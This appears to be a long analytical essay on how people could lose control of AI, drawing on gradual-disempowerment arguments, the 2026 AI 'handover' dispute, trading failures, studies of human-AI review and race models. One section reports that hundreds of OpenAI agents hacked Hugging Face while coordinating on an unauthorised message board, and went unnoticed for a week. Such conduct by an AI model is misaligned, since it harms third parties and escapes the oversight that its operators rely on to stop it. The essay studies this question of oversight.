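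A forum post, *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, argues that AI would need only a slight but consistent advantage to take control. Its example, however, shows an enormous advantage. In an online game where every 1,500 rating points triple a player's odds of winning, a lead of 12,000 points gives odds of 6,561 to 1. A player who wins 51% of rounds would win a match of 1,001 rounds only about 74% of the time, and would need around 10,000 rounds to be 98% sure of winning. A slight edge can therefore decide a very long contest between players who start as equals. But a strong chess player can lose to a weaker one if he starts without his queen, and people would similarly start with an advantage over AI because they own the computers and the power stations. That advantage would last only while people kept control of them.

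### Too costly to take back

People can also lose control without any conflict. An insurer, for example, can gradually become unable to manage without its AI system as claims staff leave, the firm stops training new ones, and other departments rearrange their work around the system's speed.

At first, the insurer could go back fairly easily. It would need 13 or 14 people to read all its claims, and it could probably hire them from other insurers. Once every insurer has made the same change, there will be nowhere to hire them from. The shortage may begin even before AI can do the whole job. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect people to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace, which would make AI more necessary.

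People can depend on a technology and still control it. No modern city could give up electricity, but people still decide what to use it for. Depending on AI is different when the AI makes decisions for them.

### How people could lose influence even if every AI system is aligned

Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because people influence them, both deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and by being needed. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so most firms must sell things that workers want to buy. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in armies, and any of these people can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for educated workers and motivated soldiers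 gave states a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

AI could remove that need. If firms no longer depend on workers, strikes lose their force and people lose the consumer power that their wages gave them. If taxes on AI companies fund the government and machines do its policing, the government has much less reason to keep citizens content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on revenue from oil or similar sources, so they depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them.

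Human control could weaken even if every AI system did just what its user asked. One company's system might find a lawful way to cut the company's wage bill. Another might lobby for lower taxes on computing because its owners told it to. The finance ministry's system might correctly advise that revenue now depends on five AI companies, so keeping them in the country matters more than retraining workers. The police's systems would never refuse an order. Workers would then have lost their bargaining power, and ministers would have less reason to listen to them. Nobody would have chosen that result, and no user could have prevented it by correcting their own system.

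One remedy is to tax AI profits and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on the state for their income, which gives the state more power over them just as it needs them less. People might also see little reason to act in time. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise for a while as AI spreads and then collapse before AI has taken over every task, so a government that watched wages for signs of trouble would be reassured until quite late.

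The argument may underestimate the influence that people exert deliberately. Pensioners in many countries no longer work but have a great deal of political power, because they vote and governments respond. Norway had built its institutions before it grew rich on oil, and it remained a democracy. But pensioners live in societies that still depend on their working relatives, and Norway still needs Norwegian workers and soldiers, so neither case shows what would happen if a state needed almost nobody. The history of oil states makes it plausible that people would lose influence, but it gives much less support to the further claim by Kulveit and colleagues that the loss could become permanent and even lead to extinction.

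### The handover dispute

In late 2026, AI companies began to argue in public about whether people should ever let AI govern. According to NDTV Profit, Axios reported on 25 November, citing unnamed sources, that top AI executives were pushing back against an idea supposedly widespread at Anthropic, namely that people should let superintelligent AI make some of their decisions for them. According to Obsolete, Axios also described a slide from several years earlier, made public through litigation, with the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide shows that someone at Anthropic once wrote this down, but it is weak evidence of what the company now intends.

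Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that the claim was an "absurd" description of his views. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have always promised better or faster decisions than democracy can make. Even if they were right, he argued, people should not give up legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency, and he said the same of government by AI. The critic thezvi found the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements and called Axios's framing uncharitable.

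Amodei distinguished governing from automating specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He supported much of that automation, but he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. He thought other companies took much the same approach to automation in practice, and accused some of their chief executives of repeating slogans about human control for commercial and political advantage.

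Rivals had made such statements. Earlier that month Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said that he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called handover a "silent consensus" in AI safety circles, though he said not everyone who held the view thought handover was good. Ball's remark shows how easily people in this dispute can mistake a forecast for a wish, since someone who predicts that AI will end up in charge may be trying to prevent it.

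OpenAI has also endorsed something close to the stronger version of premise 2, that control would become empty. Explaining why it wants to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people, the company warned that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". It added that its models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. The statement shows that people can accept the premise without expecting AI to rebel, though it isn't independent evidence that the premise is true.

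Thezvi's main criticism applies to all the companies. He argues that every proposed alternative to handover is worse or too unstable to last, and that the only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. He discusses the computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal to keep people in control by using AI to monitor other AI, while aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones. By thezvi's account, Barak thinks that people would quickly lose control on the current path, and his proposal needs a cap on the rate of progress that he doesn't know how to set. Thezvi has not shown that a stable alternative is impossible. But if premise 2 is true, a company that rejects handover and still builds superintelligence needs such an alternative, and promising to keep people in charge isn't enough.

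Amodei proposes democratic oversight as the answer, but Obsolete objects that he has already made the most important decision, whether to build the technology, without asking anyone. Oversight could also come too late. Amodei told an interviewer that joint oversight by democratic governments would take years to arrange, but he has written that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027.

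### Is a chosen handover a loss of control?

If people freely voted, by a large majority, to let AI govern, they would be exercising control when they voted but might have none afterward. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests that people are not permanently disempowered, however much they delegate, as long as they have realistic means of getting their authority back. By this test, a chosen handover is delegation if people can reverse it and a loss of control if they can't.

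People need a realistic way to take back control from AI, as well as a legal one. Suppose a country lets AI set its interest rates under a law that parliament can quickly repeal. At first, the central bank keeps its economists, who could take over within a month. Twenty years later, they have retired, universities have stopped teaching their subject, and banks have built their systems around rates that change every minute. Parliament can still repeal the law, but only by causing a financial crisis, so the country has handed over its monetary policy even though nobody voted to make the change permanent.

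A permanent handover of control to AI differs from other irreversible choices because it also gives up later decisions, including the decision to admit that the handover was a mistake. A government that floods a valley to build a dam can't bring the valley back, but it can still decide what to do next. The handover from each generation to its children is harder to distinguish, because it can't be reversed either. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* points out that children have generally been smarter than their parents, so giving way to something smarter ought to feel fairly normal. But when parents lose control, humanity keeps it, because the children are human and share most of their parents' needs, and no one can assume that AI will share them.

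Obsolete also sharply distinguishes individuals who choose to hand over particular decisions of their own from a few technologists who make that choice permanently for everyone else.

Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing also looks weak when we consider reversibility. The distinction is clear enough for a self-driving car, but governing consists largely of tasks, such as drafting laws, forecasting revenue and assessing evidence, and a state could automate them one at a time without ever deciding to let AI govern. Amodei's own exception for AI that builds its successors suggests judging a system by whether people could still understand and undo what it had done, even when its work looks like an ordinary task.

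### People already direct experts and software

The most natural objection to premise 2 is that people routinely direct experts. Patients choose surgeons, ministers direct nuclear engineers, and shareholders who could not run a factory appoint managers who can. If people could not really control those who outperform them, these arrangements would fail far more often than they do. They work because the less expert person has help from outside the relationship, and some of that help would carry over to AI better than the rest.

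Part of human control comes from the law. A surgeon who operates drunk can lose her licence or go to prison. A court can't imprison a program, but it can fine the company that runs the program, which gives the company a reason to be careful. This would work as long as courts could establish what went wrong and who was responsible. It would work less well in the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear, where AI drafts and interprets so much law that people can't use the legal system without AI's help.

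A patient can also ask another surgeon for a second opinion. AI could make second opinions so cheap that people get them far more often, which is an advantage over human experts. But a second copy of the same model does not provide an independent opinion, and models from different companies may share blind spots if their developers trained them on similar data. Rival systems would protect people only if they made different mistakes and did not cooperate against their users.

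People often judge work they don't understand by its results. A passenger who knows no aerodynamics can see that the plane has landed. Visible results also explain much of people's success with software. This check would still work for tasks whose results appear quickly and are easy to judge. It would offer little protection when a pension reform takes thirty years to show its effects, or when a system has learned to make poor results look good.

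The last protection is that experts are people. A surgeon needs a salary and sleep, cares what her colleagues think, and may become a patient in the same hospital. An engineer who advises on a dam may live downstream of it. Neither can copy herself. These facts keep experts' interests reasonably close to those of the people they serve, and none of them applies to an AI system. They still apply to the people who own and run AI companies, who need customers and can go to prison. Fear of punishment would lead these people to restrain their systems, but only while they could tell what the systems were doing.

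## How well do people oversee machines that are faster or better than they are?

If premise 2 is true, people should have trouble controlling machines that are much faster than they are or that make better decisions. Stock trading has been a test of the effect of speed for years. Trading programs place orders in thousandths of a second while people supervise them. The programs in two of the best-known failures followed simple rules, so superior judgement played no part in those failures.

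### What supervisors could do in the time they had

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) uses trading records to reconstruct what followed. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Under that rule, the program sold faster whenever others traded more, even if they were trading more because they were panicking. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. The contracts lost 5.1% of their value in 13 minutes, and by then the orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

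At that point an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what is happening in a market, so probably no one used the pause to decide whether reopening was safe. People had exercised their control earlier, when they wrote the rule. The timing suggests that the pause helped prices recover, though one case can't prove it, and Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more pauses of this kind.

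The safeguard covered only that contract. Many individual shares kept falling, and within 20 minutes traders had made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from the shares' starting prices. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets.

Two years later, on 1 August 2012, the brokerage firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unintended trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, found in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) that a technician had copied new software to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held old code that could no longer detect when it had completed an order, so it kept resending orders. That server made 4 million trades while handling 212 customer orders.

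Starting about 90 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the error, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as warnings. When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool didn't show the limit or raise an alarm, lagged when trading was heavy, and couldn't stop orders. Technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made those servers fail as the eighth had.

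People at Knight could have disconnected the system at any time. If the losses built up evenly, disconnecting it after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million. But Knight had no rule for when to disconnect it, and the SEC also thought that a simple double-check of the servers could have prevented the whole event. The case is therefore better evidence of poor preparation than of any limit on what people can control. However, the reply from human ingenuity depends on people learning from small failures how to avoid large ones, which Knight failed to do. It had lost nearly $7.5 million to a different automation error ten months earlier and had fixed little beyond that particular fault.

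The firm paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a 2010 rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

### Automatic halts

Regulators responded to the flash crash by relying less on people's reactions. A month after the crash, Ellis's *SEC OKs 'flash crash' fix* (2010) reported the first new rule, which halted trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013 exchanges began replacing this rule with price bands. According to Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*, trades in the most liquid shares must stay within 5% of a reference price, and trades in most others within 10%. If nobody can trade inside the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Over 90% of the episodes in which a price reaches the edge of its band end in less than five seconds, according to the SEC's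 *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019), so the market nearly always corrects itself before a supervisor could do anything useful.

The halts themselves caused problems on 24 August 2015. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, counted 302 exchange-traded funds, out of 1,569, whose prices moved enough to trigger a pause. These funds hold baskets of assets such as shares, and investors trade the funds themselves like shares. Other safeguards had kept nearly half of the securities in the funds from opening on time at the New York Stock Exchange, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Traders had less information for pricing the funds, and the funds' prices plunged, triggering 1,278 halts. In 2017 exchanges changed how they reopen trading, and in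 2019, nine years after the flash crash, the SEC made the price bands permanent.

This case supports the reply. People found a fault, built a remedy that works at machine speed, then found and fixed faults in the remedy. They kept control by setting rules in advance instead of trying to judge each trade. But markets are unusually easy to control in this way. A price is a single number that a program can monitor, exchanges can cancel clearly mistaken trades, and a five-minute halt does little harm. A similar safeguard for AI that gives legal advice would first require finding a number that changes when the advice is bad.

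### Do people improve a better machine's decisions?

Speed was the only obstacle to oversight at Knight Capital, since any clerk could have seen that the orders were wrong. When a machine's decisions are also better than its overseer's, the overseer may make things worse even with enough time to intervene.

The standard evidence comes from experiments that compare people alone, AI alone, and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 of them. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Adding AI improved the result where people were better, but adding a person lowered it where AI was better.

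Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, code or images. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they drew on 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, an average result with AI's help would beat about 70% of the results people get without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Its average result would beat only about 36% of the results from the better one.

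Part of that shortfall could be due to luck. The researchers count whichever scored higher in the experiment as "the better of the two", and the winner will sometimes have been lucky. If a person and an AI system were equally good, and an experiment took 50 results from each, luck alone would make the winner look about 0.08 standard deviations better than it was, which is too little to explain a gap of 0.35.

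One better reason for caution is that the experiments differed enormously, so their average is a poor guide to any particular job. Few of them tested AI alone, and those that did may be unusual. AI agents also did most of the reviewing for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage. Still, the 2026 analysis found an effect in the same direction as the older one, and the two share almost no studies.

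### Automation bias and the case for removing the reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without looking hard for evidence against it. A doctor might miss a tumour that the software didn't mark, or treat a healthy patient because the software marked a tumour by mistake. The habit is understandable, because a reviewer who has found nothing wrong with the last 500 decisions will expect to find nothing wrong with the next one, and will usually be right.

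Automation bias explains why reviewers fail to improve on a good system, but it can't explain why they do worse than the system. When a reviewer accepts a system's mistake, the result is the same as if she hadn't reviewed it. She does worse than the system only if she rejects right answers more often than she corrects wrong ones.

Suppose the system gets a share e of its decisions wrong. The reviewer corrects a share c of those errors, and she spoils a share s of the decisions that were right. She improves accuracy only if

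c × e > s × (1 − e), which is the same as e > s / (c + s)

Suppose the claims manager corrects half of the errors she reviews and spoils 5% of the correct decisions. Her review then improves accuracy only if the system gets more than about 9% of claims wrong. If it gets 20% of 1,000 claims wrong, she corrects 100 and spoils 40, which raises accuracy from 80% to 86%. If the insurer then buys a system that gets only 4% wrong, she corrects 20 and spoils 48, which lowers accuracy from 96% to 93.2%. She is as good at her job as before, but the insurer can now show that customers get more correct decisions without her.

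In this way, evidence about accuracy becomes a reason to remove the human. The reasoning is correct within its limits, even for an insurer without competitors.

But it treats all errors as equally bad. If each error the manager catches costs three times as much as one she causes, she is still worth keeping (20 × 3 is 60, against 48). It also assumes that the system won't get worse. If a faulty update pushed the error rate to 15%, she would again correct more claims than she spoiled, but by then she might have left. Someone has to notice the increase, and experiments that score accuracy on a fixed set of tasks don't measure the value of noticing it.

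The insurer could also have her review only the kinds of claim that she judges better than the system does. The 2026 analysis somewhat supports this, since combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues call that finding exploratory, because studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. Dividing the work also requires knowing which parts people still do better, and that changes with each new model.

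### More work than anyone can read

Software companies usually ask a second programmer to check each change before it goes into the product. Suppose a company produces 1,000 changes a day and each takes 30 minutes to review. Reviewing them all takes 500 hours, which would occupy about 63 people for a full eight-hour day. If AI doubles the output, the company needs 125 reviewers, or the same 63 have 15 minutes for each change.

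*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told it in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of changes per engineer within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 changes a month to 44.3. After allowing for trends that affected everyone at the firm, the researchers attributed a gain of about 46% to AI. The exact figure is uncertain because developers chose for themselves when to start using it.

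The total number of code changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because the firm had more people writing code. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to check. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

People reviewed more changes than before, but the number they did not review grew faster. For every 100 changes before the target, there were about 310 by the end. People reviewed 89 of the first 100 and about 211 of the 310, so the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Much of the extra reviewing was also cursory. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled.

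It's unclear whether this did any harm. The share of changes that undid earlier ones didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with repairs than with new features. The old reviews may have caught little that mattered, or the AI reviewers may have caught most of it. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects and don't show how easy the code will be to maintain. The study also doesn't test whether the firm's engineers still understand their product well enough to find a serious fault, which matters more for control than the number of routine repairs.

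This firm was unusually keen on AI and let its developers use as much of it as they liked. Evidence is more mixed from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose to change. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by people working with AI in these projects closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of what one would expect from a careful project.

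*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the code's author had reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, a rate that had barely changed since early 2024. For changes with traces of AI, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally, which suggests a small number of prolific contributors produced it. For contributors who ran fleets of AI agents, the rate was below 30%.

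The agents don't fully explain that last figure. The same group had a review rate of only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so some of these people were already working with little supervision. The agents seem mainly to have increased the number of changes. An engineer who submits 20 changes with a review rate of 50% leaves 10 unread, while one who uses a fleet of agents to submit 500 with a review rate of 30% leaves 350 unread.

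### Users who hand over their own judgement

Programmers stop reading because they have too much to read, but people who ask a chatbot for personal advice can take as long as they like over each answer, and nobody makes them follow it.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote the paper, and their co-author Raymond Douglas also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They didn't count simply relying on a tool or losing a skill because of it.

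Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could badly distort a user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. That means up to 1,500 in the sample, and at the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have up to 100,000 a day. Some users asked Claude dozens of times to write the exact wording of their romantic messages, and appeared to send them unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

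These figures mostly measure potential for harm, because the researchers could see single conversations but usually not what people did afterwards. They found clear evidence of actual harm in only some cases.

More worryingly, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. AI companies use ratings like these to train their models, so a company that trained only for approval could end up with a model that takes over more of its users' judgement. In a separate test, a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless also sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer. Sharma and colleagues point out that some people may really want to defer, but a user's approval is still poor evidence that the user remains in charge.

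Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common among conversations that users had rated. The cause is unclear. The group of people submitting ratings may have changed, or the same people may have come to trust AI with more personal matters.

### How soon did people notice the Hugging Face attack?

From 11 to 13 July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, but OpenAI says it did not find out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

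OpenAI then moved to contain the agents and later paused some of its training. Nothing suggests that it had lost the ability to switch them off, but it couldn't use that ability during the attack because it didn't know there was anything to stop. The incident resembles Knight Capital's, except that Knight's staff could see within minutes that something was wrong, while OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own systems until a week after it ended.

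It took even longer to work out why the agents had behaved as they did. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on 26 August. That is a reasonable pace for an accident investigation, and the findings may well help prevent another attack of the same kind, but they came too late to stop this one. If the agents had done something irreversible on the first day, OpenAI would not have found out until more than a week later.

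## Why would competition push people to give up control?

A company that can't keep up with its AI system could hire more reviewers or give the system less to do. Premise 3, that competition punishes those who keep control, is meant to explain why the company may do neither. This can happen even if its managers are neither greedy nor careless, because each firm's best choice depends on what its rivals do. Firms that each make a sensible choice for themselves can all end up worse off than if they had all chosen differently.

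### Two insurers and one decision

Suppose two insurers settle claims with the same AI system, and each must decide whether to keep its human reviewers. The table shows each insurer's yearly profit in millions.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 5 |
| **A drops review** | A earns 5, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

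If only one of two insurers drops review, it can charge less and take most of the other's customers. When both drop it, neither has a price advantage and both pay for mistakes that reviewers would have caught.

Insurer A earns more by dropping review, whatever B does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if B keeps review, and 2 instead of 1 if B drops it. B can reason the same way, so both drop review and earn 2 each, when they could have earned 3 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Explaining the problem to the two firms doesn't solve it, because even if they promised each other to keep review, each would earn more by breaking the promise.

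A penalty above 2 for dropping review would solve the problem. Dropping review gains an insurer 2 if its rival keeps it and 1 if its rival has dropped it, so with that penalty an insurer does better to keep review in either case. With a penalty of 1.5, only one insurer would drop review, because the other would then do better to keep it.

Firms that compete for many years can also punish each other. Suppose each insurer keeps review for as long as the other does, and drops it for good once the other has. A firm that drops review first gains 2 in the first year and loses 1 in every year after that, so it loses overall if competition lasts more than two further years. This threat can deter a firm only if the other would notice that it had dropped review. It also fails if whoever gets ahead now will stay ahead for good, because the other firm couldn't punish it later.

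### A race that only one team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that winner-takes-all case. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

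A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on whether the second team finds it worthwhile to overtake. Δ is the leader's advantage in capability.

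1. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ.
2. If it does, its AI works with a probability just under s − Δ, so winning this way is worth about s − Δ to it.
3. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team.
4. It therefore stays behind if s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

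Suppose the lead is 0.2, a fifth of what a team could gain by abandoning all its precautions. If enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The leader can be completely safe only if enmity is 0.2 or less.

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, partly because the best two of many teams tend to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the paper's formula gives a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. Extra teams don't add danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more to winning than skipping precautions does. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

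More surprisingly, the chances of disaster in the same example fall to 50% and 80% when no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Each team then sacrifices less safety because it might have won the race without doing so, whereas a team that knows a rival is just behind also knows it will lose if it is cautious.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure a real company's lead in units of safety. The teams also choose only once and can't respond to each other, which matters a great deal.

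### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that every team wants to win. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that firms may race even when they would rather the prize didn't exist. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and shift them towards speed as the number of firms grows. Above a critical number of firms, winning has a negative expected value for the winner, yet the firms still race. Dziuda explained in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain how an executive can sincerely fear a technology, ask for regulation and still build it as fast as possible, though it would apply equally to one who only pretended to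 be afraid.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how rivalry affects the speed at which three companies move from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company benefits from delay because safety research has more time to work. In the race, a company accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least 0.083, on a scale where small values are roughly probabilities. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, the companies would accept the month for a reduction of 0.0025. Of the difference, 0.005 arises because each company ignores the danger it creates for the others, and the remaining 0.075 comes from the chance to take a commercial prize from them.

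In this scenario, the race takes 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time, while the common rule takes 69 months and has a 6% chance of catastrophe. With only two companies, racing takes about 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. But Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, then set the strength of the contest so that companies would race that fast. The model therefore can't show that companies are racing at this speed, only how much the prize must matter to them if they are. The prize's share of the extra risk also depends on the order in which Gan makes changes to the model: it is about 91% if he removes the prize first, and about 39% if he first makes each company count all the danger it creates.

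The same model suggests that rivals would use up part of any improvement in safety. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the companies kept to their old speed. But they would speed up, and the risk would end up at 66%. Precautions would still help in this case, so the result doesn't support the strong form of premise 4, that no precaution will change the outcome.

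Firms can also restrain themselves out of self-interest alone. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the danger is low, racing is the stable outcome. When it is high, constant racing is no longer stable, and the firms can hold each other to a safer pace. In between, either racing or pacing can be stable, so the outcome depends on how each firm expects the other to act. Real firms would have to rely on their own estimates of the danger, and a firm that wrongly thought it small would race.

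In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh examined what happens when a firm can't immediately see that its rival has stopped. If news travels slowly enough, a firm that stops gains nothing, because its rival will carry on for a long time before it notices. The two firms may then never stop, which would make disaster certain. The same happens if each firm strongly suspects that the other is reckless and would never stop. With moderate trust, faster news can do harm at first, since each firm may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

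Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, but their finding concerns a different kind of information. A firm that knows how strong a rival is can work out how much safety it must give up to win. If it learns that the rival has paused, it has a reason to pause too, provided it still has time to respond. A policy of openness could therefore help or harm, depending on which of these facts it revealed.

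All these models assume that firms calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a race in pairs. Players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate reward. The more often a player chose the unsafe option, the greater the risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

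When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had. In the two fullest analyses, the odds were nearly twice as high. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests, since one of those analyses found a significant effect of race position and the other did not. Also, a player's unsafe choice could ruin only that player, not both. Still, the experiment gives some reason to think that people copy a rival's risks even when the size of the danger barely affects their choices.

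### How delegation could spread without a decision

Suppose insurers choose at random how much to delegate to AI, and delegating more makes an insurer cheaper to run. The insurers that delegate more grow, while the others shrink or close. Eventually most of the surviving insurers delegate heavily, although nobody decided that the industry should.

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks made a broader argument of this kind in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires variation, differences in survival or spread that depend on that variation, and a way to pass on what succeeded, but it doesn't require genes. Insurers, for example, differ in how much they delegate, those differences may affect which insurers survive, and successful practices persist because firms keep their habits and copy one another.

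Hendrycks (2024) applied the argument to AI systems as well as the firms that use them. In lecture slides with the same title, he argued that selection produces selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, and that future AI agents will therefore have selfish tendencies that erode human control. "Selfish" is a technical term here, which *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies to any trait that expands AI's influence at people's expense, even without malice. A system that replaces thousands of workers would count, and so would one that helps engineers build a more capable successor that people understand less well.

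Selection among firms can be very slow. Suppose insurers that delegate heavily to AI start with 10% of the market and grow by 10% a year, while the others grow by 5%. The first group would need about 47 years to reach half the market. If the others instead shrank by 20% a year, it would take about seven. Delegation would spread faster if the other insurers copied the first group, but then their managers would be choosing to delegate, and a law or a change of mind could stop them. The argument that delegation can spread without anyone choosing it is therefore stronger where cautious firms fail quickly than where they only grow more slowly.

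Selection has even less effect among frontier companies because there are only a handful of them. If a careful company had a 10% chance of failing each year and a careless one had a 5% chance, the careful company would still have a 59% chance of surviving five years, against 77% for the other. Chance, investors' patience and a few people's decisions would matter more than a difference of that size. The race models describe these companies better, while selection better describes the thousands of ordinary firms that use AI, where many can fail without anyone noticing a pattern.

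In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the minimum conditions for natural selection but deny that this makes AI selfish. They compare AI development to animal breeding, where people could select for obedience by choosing which dogs reproduced. AI developers also plan ahead, redesign their systems in large leaps and borrow ideas from rivals, whereas natural selection mostly works through small changes passed from parent to child. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision and competed for survival. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry describes a later paper by biologists and AI scholars that warns of "evolvable AI" and argues against his and Friederich's more reassuring view.

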